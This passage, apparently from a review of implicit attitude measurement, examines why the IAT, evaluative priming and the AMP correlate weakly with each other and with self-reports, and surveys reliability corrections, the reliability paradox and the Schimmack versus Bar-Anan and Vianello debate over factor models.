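| IAT with priming, different sessions | .18 |

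Most of the disagreement therefore appears even when students repeat the same task. A student's IAT score only weakly predicted the same student's IAT score at another session, and it predicted the priming score only somewhat less well. Questionnaire scores, by comparison, correlated at about .80 across sessions. Cunningham and colleagues suspected that some of this stability came from people wanting to give consistent answers.

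### How .19 became .63

The average correlation between different indirect tasks, across all three tasks and all pairs of sessions, was .19. The researchers attributed the low correlation to measurement error and used a latent-factor model to estimate what the correlations would be without it. For each task, the model inferred a latent factor, an unobserved variable, from what the scores in the four sessions had in common. A student who scored high on the IAT in every session would be high on the IAT factor, while the model would treat a single high score mostly as error. The correlations between the three tasks' factors averaged .63.

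This resembles the attenuation correction but removes more than within-session noise. An IAT score has a part that lasts from session to session, a part that is consistent within one session but gone by the next, and noise from individual trials. Cronbach's alpha measures consistency within a session, so it treats the first two parts as reliable, while the latent factor keeps only the first.

The average alphas were .78 for the IAT and .64 for priming. In a rough calculation, correcting the observed correlation of .19 for these alone raises it to .19/√(.78 × .64), or about .27. The average correlation between sessions for the three indirect tasks was coincidentally also .27. Using that figure as the reliability of both tasks instead gives a corrected correlation of .19/.27, or about .70. Removing the noise within sessions therefore adds only .08, and most of the gain comes from removing whatever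 changed between sessions. The model's estimate for the IAT and priming was .55, which is lower than .70 but still twice what the alphas alone would justify.

Cunningham and colleagues described the analysis as a correction for inconsistency between items, but it removed much more than that. In a separate analysis, they estimated that only 46 per cent of the IAT's consistent variance was lasting, compared with 68 per cent for priming and 36 per cent for the IAT with a deadline. They reported the square roots of these figures (.68, .83 and .60) as stability indices and called the measures quite stable.

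If students' attitudes had changed from one fortnight to the next, the change should have appeared in both tasks on the same day. But the IAT and priming correlated only slightly more within a session (.22) than between sessions (.18), and with 93 people a difference that small could be chance. *No Discriminant Validity of Implicit and Explicit Prejudice Measures*, Schimmack's 2019 post on the Replication Index blog, reanalysed the published correlations and found no consistent sign of variance that the tasks shared only within a session. Much of what changed between sessions was probably specific to one task, such as how students coped with the awkward pairing in the IAT.

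The latent correlation is a fair estimate of how well the tasks would agree if people took each one on a great many days. Researchers who give each task only once should expect a correlation of about .2. Even averaging all four sessions would raise the correlation between the IAT and priming only to about .40, according to the published figures.

The average of .63 also combines unlike pairs. Priming correlated at .55 with the IAT and .53 with the IAT that had a deadline, which implies a correlation of about .81 between the two IATs. Because these are versions of the same task, their correlation is closer to a measure of reliability than of convergence. Cunningham and colleagues fit a model in which a single general factor lay behind all three tasks, and concluded that each task taps the same representation. But the model's good fit is weak evidence for this, because its three loadings can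 be adjusted to reproduce almost any three positive correlations. The correlations imply loadings of about .9 for each IAT and .6 for priming, so the general factor accounts for only about 36 per cent of the lasting variance in priming scores.

Priming also had the weakest link to prejudice in Schimmack's reanalysis. In his model, every score, including the questionnaire's, depends directly on a single prejudice factor. The average loadings were .47 for the IAT, .51 for the IAT with a deadline, .40 for the questionnaire and .29 for priming. Based on the squared loadings, the factor accounts for about 22 per cent of the variance in a single session's IAT scores and 8 per cent for priming. The model fitted roughly as well as the original, although Cunningham and colleagues had written that a single factor would not fit. Schimmack adjusted his model several times to suit data from only 93 people,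 so the exact loadings are uncertain.

### Why strong effects can rank people poorly

In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) argued that tasks with strong average effects often rank individuals poorly. They gave students seven well-known laboratory tasks, none of them about attitudes, and repeated them three weeks later. In the Stroop task, people identify the colour of a word that may spell the name of another colour. In the flanker task, they report the direction of an arrow surrounded by others that may point the opposite way. Conflicting information slows people down in both tasks, and the Stroop effect is among the most dependable findings in psychology. Across two samples, the reliability of individual scores was .60 and .66 for the Stroop effect and .40 and .57 for the flanker effect. Several other effects had reliabilities near zero.

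The explanation lies in two formulas. Setting aside any change in the group's average between sessions, retest reliability is

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Experimenters test whether an effect exists with a t statistic, which is the average effect divided by its standard error. The standard error grows as people differ more from one another. Large variance between people therefore helps a test rank individuals but makes an average effect harder to detect in an experiment.

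Suppose two tasks each slow 50 people by an average of 50 milliseconds, and the error in each person's score has a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds. People's true effects have a standard deviation of 12 milliseconds in the first task and 30 in the second, so the reliabilities are 144/(144 + 225), or .39, and 900/(900 + 225), or .80. An experimenter would choose the first task because its t statistic is larger (about 18, compared with 11), but the second is better for comparing individuals. Experimental psychologists have kept the tasks that work well in experiments for decades, so Hedge and colleagues are not surprised that many of these tasks rank people badly.

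Subtraction makes the problem worse. In one sample, average response times in the flanker task had reliabilities of .74 on trials without conflict and .66 on trials with it, but the difference between them had a reliability of .40. People who are fast in one condition tend to be fast in the other, so subtracting removes much of the variation between people while keeping the noise from both averages. Cunningham and colleagues also found that both components of their own tasks were highly reliable but the difference between them was not.

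This explains the race results for the priming task better than those for the IAT. Hedge and colleagues found that most of their key measures were about as unreliable within a session as between sessions, and concluded that differences between people were too small relative to measurement noise. That fits the priming task reasonably well, since its consistency within a session was modest. It fits the IAT less well because the IAT's consistency was .78 within a session but its scores correlated at only .32 between sessions, which suggests that something systematic changed.

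Researchers also can't assume that noisy tasks would agree if the noise were removed. Psychologists often treat the Stroop and flanker effects as measures of the same ability to control responses. In the data from Hedge and colleagues, the two effects correlated at .14, or .25 after correction for noise. *A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks* analysed those data with a model that separates the noise of individual trials from differences between people, and the evidence favoured no correlation. But the correlation between two measures of how well people withhold a key press rose from .52 to .90 with correction. Because the IAT and priming have low reliability, they might or might not agree if the noise were removed.

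### Faces as individuals or as members of a race

Olson and Fazio thought the two tasks measured different things. In an IAT on race, people must sort each face or name by race. In evaluative priming they sort only the words, and may notice that a face is young, female or attractive rather than its race. The priming score would then reflect reactions to the particular people shown, while the IAT score would reflect associations with the racial categories.

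Two earlier experiments supported this distinction. Jan De Houwer gave British participants an IAT with the categories "British" and "foreign", but included a British mass murderer and Albert Einstein among the names. Participants showed a preference for British over foreign whether the individual was admired or hated. Livingston and Brewer found that faces with more typically Black features produced more negative responses in priming, but that this difference disappeared when they told people to pay attention to race.

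Olson and Fazio's own experiment varied how people looked at the faces during priming. The 92 White undergraduates whose data they analysed all sorted adjectives as good or bad after seeing faces of several races, each for 315 milliseconds. The researchers told 49 students to study the faces for a memory test, as in the usual procedure, and the other 43 to keep a running count of the faces of each race. Everyone then did a race IAT with names, presented as a separate study.

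In the table, a positive agreement figure means that students who appeared more prejudiced on priming also did so on the IAT. The figure is a standardised regression slope, which can be read much like a correlation here.

| | Studying the faces | Counting races |
|---|---|---|
| Share scoring on the anti-Black side in priming | 52% | 74% |
| Agreement between priming and the IAT | −.18 | .28 |
| Correlation between halves of the priming task | .04 | .39 |

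The slope of −.18 did not differ reliably from zero, but the difference between the two groups was only just significant. On the IAT, 79 per cent of students scored on the anti-Black side, close to the percentage who did so on the priming task when people counted races.

Counting races also made the priming task much more reliable (last row of the table), which would increase its correlation with the IAT even if it still measured the same thing. Adjusting the correlations between halves to the full length of each task gives reliabilities of about .08 for priming when students studied the faces, .56 for priming when they counted races, and .69 for the IAT. If the true correlation was .55 in both groups, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated for lasting scores, the expected correlations would be about .13 for students who studied the faces and .34 for those who counted races. The groups were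 too small to rule out those values.

Olson and Fazio anticipated the objection. They argued that the low reliability was itself partly a result of how people saw the faces, because someone who does not notice race will produce a difference between Black and White faces that is essentially noise. In support, they reported that the correlation between halves rose to .46 among the 15 students with the most extreme scores in the usual procedure. This is weak evidence because selecting extreme scorers creates a correlation by itself, since someone can have an extreme total only if the two halves do not cancel out. If both halves were pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution, choosing the 15 most extreme people out of 49 would produce a correlation of about .44.

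Their better argument is that the usual version of priming had predicted people's behaviour in earlier studies, which a score consisting only of noise could not do. The averages also favour their account. The average priming score was exactly neutral among students who studied the faces and clearly negative toward Black people among those who counted races. Random error can hide differences between people, but it does not push a group's average in one direction. Attention to race therefore changed what the task measured, although the experiment cannot show how much of the improved agreement with the IAT came from that change.

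The same idea might explain why Cunningham and colleagues found some agreement where Fazio's laboratory had found none. Their students saw only Black and White faces, answered questions about racism and did two IATs at each session, so they almost certainly knew the study was about race. The priming scores give this explanation mixed support. Scores from the first session correlated at only about .10 with those from later sessions, while the later ones correlated with one another at .40. Students may have gradually come to see the faces in terms of race, though practice with the deadline could have had the same effect. But the correlation between priming and the IAT in the same session did not increase, going from .27 in the first two sessions to .18 and then .15.

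Brauer, Wasel and Niedenthal (2000) divided indirect tasks differently, into those that measure whether prejudice comes to mind when people see a member of a group and those that measure whether people apply it in a judgement. They gave participants four indirect and two direct measures of prejudice against women, and a factor analysis produced one factor for the direct measures and two for the indirect ones. Two of the indirect tasks, both forms of priming, correlated at only .27. However, with six measures and three factors, each factor is based on very few tasks.

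The IAT may also reflect negative views that a person knows about but does not share, such as American society's frequent negative portrayals of Black people. In experiments by Olson and Fazio (2004), a "personalized" IAT designed to reduce this influence showed less prejudice among White participants than the ordinary version, and it correlated more strongly with self-reported attitudes and intentions.

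### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct way to find out whether differences between tasks cause low correlations is to remove the differences. Payne, Burkley and Stokes (2008), in *Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?*, did this for direct and indirect measures. They used the term "structural fit" for how closely two tests match in what they show people, what judgement they require and how people respond. Questionnaires on racism usually ask for opinions about society, whereas an indirect task may show a single face for a tenth of a second, and this difference alone could make their results disagree. Because a task based on response times is hard to turn into a questionnaire, the researchers used the AMP, in which the response is already a judgement of pleasantness.

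In their first study, 75 undergraduates did the usual, indirect AMP with Black and White faces as primes, rating each Chinese character on a four-point scale. In a direct version, the sequence was the same, but they rated the face and tried to ignore the character. They also completed two questionnaires, the Modern Racism Scale and the Attitudes Toward Blacks Scale.

| | Attitudes Toward Blacks | Modern Racism | Rating the face |
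|---|---|---|---|
| **Modern Racism** | .68 | | |
| **Rating the face** | .25 | .26 | |
| **Rating the character** | .25 | .24 | .64 |

Rating a face is as direct as answering a questionnaire, but the face ratings correlated with the questionnaires no more strongly than the indirect ratings did. They correlated much more strongly with the indirect version of the same task. Measurement error cannot explain this difference, because all four measures were fairly reliable. Correcting for reliability raises the correlation between the two versions of the task from .64 to about .91, but it raises the correlation between the indirect ratings and the Attitudes Toward Blacks Scale only from .25 to .34.

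The second study, with 48 students, varied the match more gradually. Some blocks used faces and others used group names, such as "Whites" or "African Americans". Before looking at the results, the researchers ranked each direct test by how similar it was to each indirect one. The indirect ratings with group names correlated at .65 with direct ratings of the same names, at .48 with a scale of how warm or cold people felt toward each group, and at .38 with the Modern Racism Scale. Across all ten comparisons, the similarity rank correlated at .90 with the size of the correlation. The ten correlations came from the same few students, so they are not independent, and the trend is less certain than the .90 suggests.

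This study also compared two indirect tasks, which bears more directly on the disagreement between the IAT and priming. The AMP with faces and the AMP with group names correlated at .50, or about .65 after correction for reliability. Both used the same procedure, so the remaining disagreement could reflect the difference between individuals and categories that Olson and Fazio had in mind. With 48 people, the uncorrected correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .25 to .69. Even so, changing the type of stimulus within one procedure appears to reduce agreement much less than switching from an IAT to a priming task.

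Tests this similar might also agree because of shared method variance. Payne and colleagues checked for this with a small multitrait-multimethod matrix in which 63 students rated Black and White faces, and beer and water, both directly and indirectly. The direct and indirect measures correlated at .44 for race and .41 for drinks. Attitudes toward race and drinks correlated between −.20 and .03, so the agreement did not come from a general way of using the rating scale. But comparing race with drinks cannot detect agreement caused by the particular photographs. The direct and indirect race tasks used the same photographs of the same men, so a participant who happened to dislike several of those faces would score similarly on both.

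A final experiment tested whether the matched tasks had become so alike that they no longer differed in the way direct and indirect measures should. The researchers encouraged some students to give their honest opinions even if they were not "politically correct", and warned others to watch for racial bias in themselves. Direct and indirect ratings correlated at .71 in the first group and .31 in the second, where students with a preference in either direction moved their direct ratings toward equality. Matching the tasks thus removed many incidental differences, but social pressure still affected direct ratings more than indirect ones, as psychologists had expected.

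### The disagreement that remains

Payne and colleagues pointed out that a latent-factor model cannot remove systematic differences between methods, which limits how much of the disagreement unreliability can explain. With day-to-day change and trial noise removed, the IAT and priming correlated at .55, so the stable part of their scores shared only about 30 per cent of its variance.

Differences between the tasks cannot explain why an IAT correlates at only .32 with the same IAT taken weeks later, when the faces, words and instructions have not changed. Matching the materials does not always produce strong agreement either. Rudolph and colleagues matched a self-esteem IAT and a go/no-go task word for word, and the two still agreed only weakly. In the AMP studies, the response scale and the judgement of pleasantness also matched, and most of the comparisons were between a direct and an indirect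 task. Researchers cannot match an IAT and a priming task this completely, because sorting by category is part of what defines an IAT.

Neither explanation settles why Fazio's laboratory found correlations around zero while Cunningham and colleagues found about .2 within a single session. The studies differed in how much they drew attention to race, but also in the priming task, where Fazio's laboratory measured speed and Cunningham and colleagues measured accuracy under a deadline. Olson and Fazio varied attention to race in a single session, and Cunningham and colleagues repeated the tasks across sessions without varying it. An experiment that varied attention to race and repeated the tasks could show whether attention makes the stable part of people's scores on the two measures more alike or only makes the priming task less noisy.

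## Seven indirect measures of three attitudes in 24,000 people

The studies of self-esteem and race each focused on one attitude, often with only about a hundred students, so they could not show whether two tasks that give different results for race would do so for every attitude. Bar-Anan and Nosek ran the same seven indirect tasks on three attitudes: preference for White over Black people, for Democrats over Republicans, and for oneself over others.

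The participants were volunteers on Project Implicit, a public website for research on attitudes, between November 2007 and May 2008. Seven tasks on three topics were too many for one sitting, so the computer randomly picked two long and two short measures for each session of about 15 minutes, and people could return for more sessions. In total, 23,413 people completed at least one measure, and 45 per cent completed more than four. The researchers could calculate the correlation between every pair of tasks, but each correlation comes only from the people who did both, on average a little under 400. A correlation of .29 in a group that size has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about .20 to .38.

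Four of the seven tasks were the IAT, evaluative priming, the AMP and the go/no-go task. In the Brief IAT, people press one key for items from two named categories, such as Democrats and good words, and another key for everything else. The single-target IAT shows only one group at a time, so Democrats share a key first with good words and then with bad ones. In the sorting paired features task, people see two items together, such as a good word and a Democrat, and sort the pair into one of four corners of the screen. All seven tasks used the same photographs and words for the groups, so differences in those materials cannot explain any disagreement among their results.

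The table shows how well the tasks agreed. The figures in brackets are corrected for unreliability, using each task's internal consistency for that topic.

| Attitude | Range of the 21 correlations between tasks | Average | IAT and Brief IAT | IAT and priming | IAT and direct measures (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | .38 to .70 | .53 | .65 (.71) | .41 (.54) | .60 |
| Race | .15 to .49 | .28 | .49 (.59) | .29 (.43) | .27 |
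| Self-esteem | −.03 to .37 | .17 | .37 (.47) | .00 (.00) | .14 |

The weakest correlation for politics was higher than the strongest for self-esteem. The choice of task mattered less than the topic. Across the three topics, a task's average correlation with the other indirect tasks ranged from .25 for priming to .41 for the Brief IAT. That gap of .16 is less than half the gap of .36 between self-esteem and politics.

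Correcting with retest correlations would give different figures. For race, these were .40 for the IAT and .18 for priming, which would limit the correlation between the two measures to .27. The observed correlation of .29 is higher than that, so the corrected correlation would be above 1, which is impossible.

For race, the IAT and priming correlated more strongly in this study than in Fazio's laboratory, where their correlations had been around zero. Bar-Anan and Nosek followed Fazio's priming procedure, including the instruction to memorise the faces, and scored it by response time, so neither feature is enough to reduce the correlation to zero. The difference more likely arose because visitors to a website known for testing attitudes, who may do several race tasks in one session, pay attention to race. Bar-Anan and Nosek acknowledged that this setting may have made all the tasks look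 better than they would elsewhere.

They also checked whether the tasks formed two families. Priming and the AMP don't ask participants to sort people into groups, so both might capture reactions to the individuals in the photographs, as Olson and Fazio had proposed for priming. If so, the two should correlate more with each other than with the IAT. But priming and the AMP correlated at .23 on average, less than the .30 between the AMP and the IAT. The average scores still suggest that the AMP picked up reactions to individuals. The race photographs showed basketball players and coaches, and participants rated the Black people in them more warmly than the White people, although they reported preferring White people in general. The AMP was the only indirect task on which the average score favoured Black people.

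### Why the attitude mattered so much

Correlations among the indirect measures were highest for politics, lower for race and lowest for self-esteem, the same order as their correlations with self-reports. Psychologists had often attributed the weak correlation between race IATs and questionnaires to self-presentation, since people have more reason to adjust their answers about race than about politics. But if indirect tasks resist self-presentation, then self-presentation should not weaken their correlations with each other.

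A simpler explanation is that people differ more in their politics. In the invented example from the discussion of method variance, the attitude contributed .25 to the variance of each score, the method .36 and random error .39. Two measures of the same attitude correlated at .25, or .41 after correction for random error. If people's attitudes were twice as far apart, the attitude would contribute four times as much variance, or 1.00, and the other two contributions would stay the same. The correlation would then be 1.00/1.75, or .57, before correction and 1.00/1.36, or .74, after it. Scores on the same two tasks can therefore correlate strongly for one attitude and weakly for another, even after correction.

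The differences between groups of participants fit this account. The two political camps differed by 1.49 standard deviations on the IAT and by .73 on priming. If between half and four fifths of the partisans were Democrats, a rough calculation puts the correlation between the two tasks within either camp at about .3, compared with .41 overall. Black and White participants differed nearly as much on the race tasks (1.12 and .57), but only about one in twelve of them was Black, so the same calculation lowers the race correlation only from .29 to .26. Within a political camp or racial group, the IAT and priming may therefore agree about as well on race as on politics. The calculation ignores people who belong to neither political camp.

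In his critique *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* (2019), Schimmack reanalysed these data and gave a related explanation. On the IAT, 90 per cent of people associated themselves with good, 78 per cent associated White people with good and 69 per cent associated Democrats with good. When nearly everyone falls on the same side, there are fewer differences between people for a test to detect. Which side of zero a person's IAT score fell on explained 38 per cent of the variance in self-reported attitudes for politics, 4 per cent for race and 1 per cent for self-esteem. The size of the score explained a further 7 per cent for politics and 6 per cent for race, but almost nothing for self-esteem. Schimmack found that the uneven split was only part of the reason, because some of the pattern remained in a statistic that does not depend on the split.

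Bar-Anan and Nosek suggested instead that the self is a less clear and more multifaceted concept than race, and that politics is the clearest of the three. That would help explain why even the IAT and the Brief IAT, which used the same words, correlated at only .47 for self-esteem after correction. But Bar-Anan and Nosek had no separate measure of how clear a concept is, and they called the idea speculation.

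### Dropping the most extreme scorers

If agreement between measures depends on how widely people differ, removing extreme scores should reduce it. Bar-Anan and Nosek repeated their analyses without the tenth of scores furthest from each task's average. The IAT's average correlation with the other indirect tasks dropped from .58 to .52 for politics, from .36 to .29 for race and from .21 to .17 for self-esteem. Even without the extreme scores, the average correlation for politics was much higher than the one for race with all scores included.

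Removing the most extreme tenth of scores inevitably lowers internal consistency. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 62 per cent of their variance remains, but the inconsistency between parts of the task does not shrink. An internal consistency of alpha should therefore fall to 1 − (1 − alpha)/.62. The table compares this prediction with the results for the race tasks.

| Race task | Alpha, everyone | Predicted after dropping extremes | Observed |
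|---|---|---|---|
| IAT | .86 | .77 | .78 |
| Brief IAT | .81 | .69 | .70 |
| Single-target IAT | .74 | .58 | .58 |
| Go/no-go | .71 | .53 | .53 |
| AMP | .66 | .45 | .10 |
| Priming | .54 | .26 | .21 |
| Sorting paired features | .52 | .23 | .26 |

Six of the seven tasks lost about as much consistency as the arithmetic predicts, so there is no sign that they work only for people with extreme attitudes. The AMP is the exception. Most of its consistency came from a few people with very large scores, and the race AMP was close to noise for everyone else. Its correlation with direct measures of racial attitudes also fell, from .31 to .13.

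Bar-Anan and Nosek had found a possible reason in 2012, when some participants reported that they had intentionally rated the picture instead of the Chinese character. The AMP worked mainly for those people, and there was little evidence that it measured attitudes in the rest, who made up between 41 and 62 per cent of the samples. A longer version, with 120 trials instead of 48, performed about as well as the best tasks. It remained acceptable without the extreme scorers, though its performance still dropped more than that of the other tasks.

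### Separating attitudes from methods

Factor models turn Campbell and Fiske's reasoning into an equation for each score:

score = a × attitude factor + m × method factor + error

The loadings a and m differ from one measure to the next. A computer program searches for the loadings, and the correlations among the factors, that best reproduce the observed correlations. A common summary of how well it succeeds is the comparative fit index (CFI):

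CFI = 1 − (χ² − df for the model) / (χ² − df for a baseline model)

Here χ² measures the mismatch between the observed correlations and those the model implies, and df is the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of quantities the program estimated. The baseline model treats all the measures as unrelated. A CFI of 0 means the model does no better than the baseline, and researchers conventionally regard values above about .95 as good.

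Nosek and Smyth took this approach in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Validation of the Implicit Association Test* (2007). They measured seven attitudes, such as preference for flowers over insects, each with an IAT and with ratings. A model with two correlated factors for each attitude, one implicit and one explicit, fitted better than a model with a single factor for each. They concluded that the IAT and self-reports measure related but distinct attitudes. Schimmack objected that each attitude had only one indirect task. Nosek and Smyth had divided each IAT into parcels to remove random error, but any consistent effect specific to one IAT still counted as part of the implicit attitude.

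*A Multi-Method Multi-Trait Test of the Dual-Attitude Perspective* (Bar-Anan & Vianello, 2018) used the data from the seven-task study to test the view that a person can have two evaluations of the same thing, one automatic and one deliberate. The model had six attitude factors, an implicit and an explicit one for each topic, and two method factors, one for all the indirect measures and one for all the direct ones. Removing the attitude factors lowered the comparative fit index (CFI) by .26, while removing the method factors lowered it by only .02.

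The implicit and explicit factors correlated at .91 for politics, .69 for race and .29 for self-esteem, which means they shared 83, 48 and 8 per cent of their variance. Even for politics, the model fitted worse when the researchers fixed the correlation at 1, and they took this as evidence for two attitudes. But in a sample this large, a small departure from 1 is easy to detect and may have a mundane cause. The AMP loaded on both the implicit and the explicit factors.

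The drop of .02 does not prove that method variance is small, because a factor for all indirect measures can capture only a tendency to score high on every kind of indirect task, whatever the topic. In the model, anything that affects only a person's race IAT counts as error. Anything that affects the IAT and closely related tasks, but not priming or the AMP, probably counts as implicit attitude, because the IAT and its relatives make up most of the indirect tasks.

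Method effects can also change direction from one topic to another. For example, someone who has particular trouble switching between the two pairings in an IAT would show larger differences in response time on every topic. This would raise their self-esteem score if they prefer themselves to others, as nearly everyone does. On the political IAT, it would make a Democrat's score more positive and a Republican's more negative. A single factor that is assumed to raise scores on every topic would mostly miss this effect, even if the effect were large on each topic.

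### One attitude or two

Schimmack's alternative model has one attitude factor for each topic, on which both direct and indirect measures load, and a second factor on which only the IAT and similar measures load. He fitted this model and a dual-attitude model to each topic separately.

| Attitude | Two attitude factors | One attitude factor and an IAT factor |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | χ² = 99.3, df = 48, CFI = .991 | χ² = 86.3, df = 50, CFI = .993 |
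| Race | χ² = 109.4, df = 48, CFI = .975 | χ² = 112.0, df = 46, CFI = .973 |
| Self-esteem | χ² = 28.6, df = 16, CFI = .950 | χ² = 31.5, df = 16, CFI = .938 |

The single-attitude model did slightly better for politics and slightly worse for the other two. Such similar results are to be expected, because the two models are nearly the same model under different names. If the implicit and explicit factors correlate at r, the implicit factor can be rewritten as

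implicit = r × explicit + √(1 − r²) × remainder

where the remainder has nothing to do with the explicit factor. With the original estimate for race, r = .69, an IAT that loads at .70 on the implicit factor loads at .70 × .69 = .48 on the explicit attitude and at .70 × .72 = .51 on the remainder. A supporter of dual attitudes calls the remainder the part of the implicit attitude that people do not report. Schimmack calls it IAT method variance. As long as only the IAT and its relatives measure it, the two descriptions imply the same correlations.

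If the remainder is an attitude, priming and the AMP should measure it too, since they are also indirect but work differently from the IAT. For race, Schimmack found that priming loaded only weakly on the implicit factor, while the AMP loaded on the explicit factor and not significantly on the implicit one. For self-esteem, both loaded very weakly on the implicit factor, as they did in Bar-Anan and Vianello's own model (.24 for the AMP and .13 for priming). Their loadings on the implicit factor were higher for politics, but there the implicit and explicit factors were almost the same.

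Schimmack found a similar result in data that Greenwald and others had collected from 1,035 people around the 2008 presidential election. After his model accounted for the racial attitude that all the measures shared, the remaining variation in IAT scores did not correlate with the remaining variation in AMP scores. This favours his reading, although the AMP is not an ideal test of it. If many people deliberately rate the picture, the AMP is partly a self-report and might miss an automatic attitude that other tasks could detect.

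In the single-attitude model, racial attitudes account for about a fifth of the variance in the Brief IAT for race, while political attitudes account for 55 per cent of the variance in the political IAT. These validity estimates depend on the assumption that any variance shared only by the IAT and its relatives comes from the method. If some of that variance reflects attitudes, the estimates are too low.

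For self-esteem, the model estimated that only 12 per cent of the variance in the Rosenberg scale was valid and that the IAT was equally valid, which Schimmack called surprising. When he fitted a single-factor model to data from Falk and colleagues, which included ratings by people who knew the participants, the Rosenberg scale had one of the highest loadings and no indirect task loaded significantly. The single "self-esteem" factor evidently represented different things in the two data sets.

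### Traits and methods that always go together

Vianello and Bar-Anan replied to Schimmack in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* (2021). They argued that analysing each topic separately loses the main advantage of a multitrait-multimethod matrix, because variance due to a method should appear across topics. They also asked why Schimmack had left out one of the indirect tasks and treated the Modern Racism Scale as a measure of political attitudes. Their new model had three method factors, one for direct measures, one for the IAT and related tasks, and one for the AMP and priming.

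Schimmack replied in *Psychologists are not immune to the Dunning-Kruger Effect* that this is not the kind of matrix Campbell and Fiske had in mind. In a full matrix, students, mothers and fathers might each rate the same five personality traits. But dual-attitude researchers assume that direct measures capture explicit attitudes and indirect measures capture implicit ones, so each kind of attitude is measured by only one kind of method. Adding topics does not separate attitude from method, because the same is true of every new topic.

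He is right about the design, but the point also applies to his own models. If nobody can measure an implicit attitude with a questionnaire, the matrix cannot show whether the IAT's remaining variance reflects an attitude or only the method. The best available substitute is to use indirect tasks that differ from each other as much as possible, and this study included few of them.

Schimmack found little support for a method factor that extends across topics. The IAT factors for race and politics correlated at −.06, and forcing them to be the same factor made the model fit worse. In Vianello and Bar-Anan's model, the race IAT loaded weakly on the IAT method factor, and the political IAT had a moderate negative loading. Schimmack objected that they never explained how a method could load negatively on its own method factor. A tendency to produce larger differences in response time could cause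 this, since it raises some people's political scores and lowers others'. Schimmack gave a similar explanation for the one link he found between topics, a positive correlation between the IAT factors for race and self-esteem. Most people associate both White people and themselves with good, so someone who can control such automatic responses will score lower on both.

Schimmack also claimed that his model fitted better, with a CFI of .983 compared with .970 for Vianello and Bar-Anan's, but much of the difference has little to do with implicit attitudes. Two of the direct measures, a rating of preference and a "feeling thermometer" from cold to warm, are almost the same question, and Vianello and Bar-Anan's model did not allow for this. It also did not allow the Modern Racism Scale, which asks about government policy, to reflect political views. When Schimmack added these links to their model,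 its CFI rose to .984, as high as his own model's. He had found the links partly from the program's list of changes that would improve the fit, so both models would need testing on new data.

These technical choices affect the main result. With the new method factors, the implicit and explicit factors for race correlated at .80. Allowing the two similar ratings to share variance beyond the explicit factor raised this to .90, because the explicit factor no longer had to account for their similarity and better reflected what all the direct measures have in common. Including Bar-Anan and Vianello's original figure, estimates for race from the same data range from .69 to .90. Those for politics stayed at about .9. The implicit factor predicted past voting better in one model, and the explicit factor did in the other.

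### Why such models are hard to estimate

*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that such problems are common. The model closest to Campbell and Fiske's reasoning has a factor for every trait and every method, and lets traits correlate with other traits and methods with other methods. When researchers fit this model, the program often fails to find a solution, or finds one with a negative variance, which is impossible. This happens even with data simulated from the model itself.

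The difficulty arises because different combinations of attitude and method effects can produce the same correlations. In one version of the invented matrix of smoking and party attitudes, the same attitude measured by different methods correlated at .43, different attitudes measured by the same method at .36, and different attitudes measured by different methods at .18. These correlations were generated from unrelated attitudes that contributed .25 to each score's variance and methods that contributed .36 and correlated with each other at .5. But attitudes that contribute .43 and correlate at .42, together with unrelated methods that contribute .18, produce the same three correlations. Methods contribute more variance than attitudes in the first solution and less than half as much in the second. No amount of data can show which solution is right, because there are four unknown quantities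 and only three different correlations.

Real tasks have unequal loadings, which give the program more information for estimating the model, but the estimates can be unstable when the loadings are similar. Researchers therefore simplify the model by assuming that methods are uncorrelated, leaving out one method factor, or replacing the method factors with correlated errors. Each choice limits what researchers can learn about methods from the model, and Marsh and colleagues report that experts do not agree on which is best.

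Their own proposal postpones the decision. The researcher first estimates a separate factor for every combination of trait and method from several items, then applies Campbell and Fiske's criteria to the correlations among these factors, with a statistical test for each. Marsh and colleagues tried this on 18,047 school students, with five constructs such as interest and achievement in each of five subjects. For the attitude data, researchers would estimate separate factors for the race IAT, the race AMP and so on. This would remove random error without deciding in advance what the IAT and its relatives have in common. Researchers would still have to judge whether the common part is attitude or method, but they could examine the correlations before a model split them into trait and method components.

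Vianello and Bar-Anan concluded that Schimmack's reanalysis is not enough to cast doubt on the IAT, because other defensible choices lead to other results. They accepted that the IAT's validation is incomplete, but still called it the best available candidate for measuring a person's automatic judgements. By the same reasoning, their own model is not enough to establish that implicit attitudes are separate from explicit ones.

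### If there is only one attitude

Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham (2021), in *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure*, questioned whether the number of attitudes a person has matters. They define automatic responses by the conditions in which they occur, such as a lack of intention or control. A person could have one evaluation of a political party and express it both in a quick sorting task and in a considered answer. In that case, a high correlation between the implicit and explicit factors would not count against the IAT.

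Schimmack replied that the correlations should not be called high. The IAT and self-ratings correlated at .63 for politics, but at only .31 for race and .13 for self-esteem. But these are correlations between observed scores, while the high values are correlations between factors, after the model has removed error. Schimmack himself had written of "high correlations between factors" in Replication Index's *Reply to Vianello, Bar-Anan, Kurdi, Ratliff, and Cunningham* (2020). His stronger reply is that researchers need a reason to use the IAT instead of a questionnaire if it measures the same attitude with more noise.

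Kurdi and colleagues also argued that attitudes arise from the interaction of a person and a situation, so IAT scores need not be stable. Schimmack pointed to a study that tested more than 3,000 medical students three times over six years. Their race IAT scores correlated at .37 to .40 between occasions, and the correlation was no lower over six years than over shorter intervals. The IAT and the feeling thermometer correlated at about .20 when taken on the same occasion and at .17 to .19 when taken years apart. Whatever the IAT shares with self-reported racial attitudes is therefore lasting. Most of the variance in a single score did not last, and some of it might still reflect passing automatic reactions that a questionnaire would miss. To find out, researchers would need to add a second, quite different indirect task on each occasion.

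## Indirect measures and discriminatory behaviour

When two tests rank people's prejudice differently, researchers can check which better predicts how people treat members of the target group. Studies have compared IAT scores with how far people sat from a Black person, how Swedish managers treated obese job applicants and how Americans voted in 2008. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found average correlations of .10 to .24 between IAT scores and behaviour.

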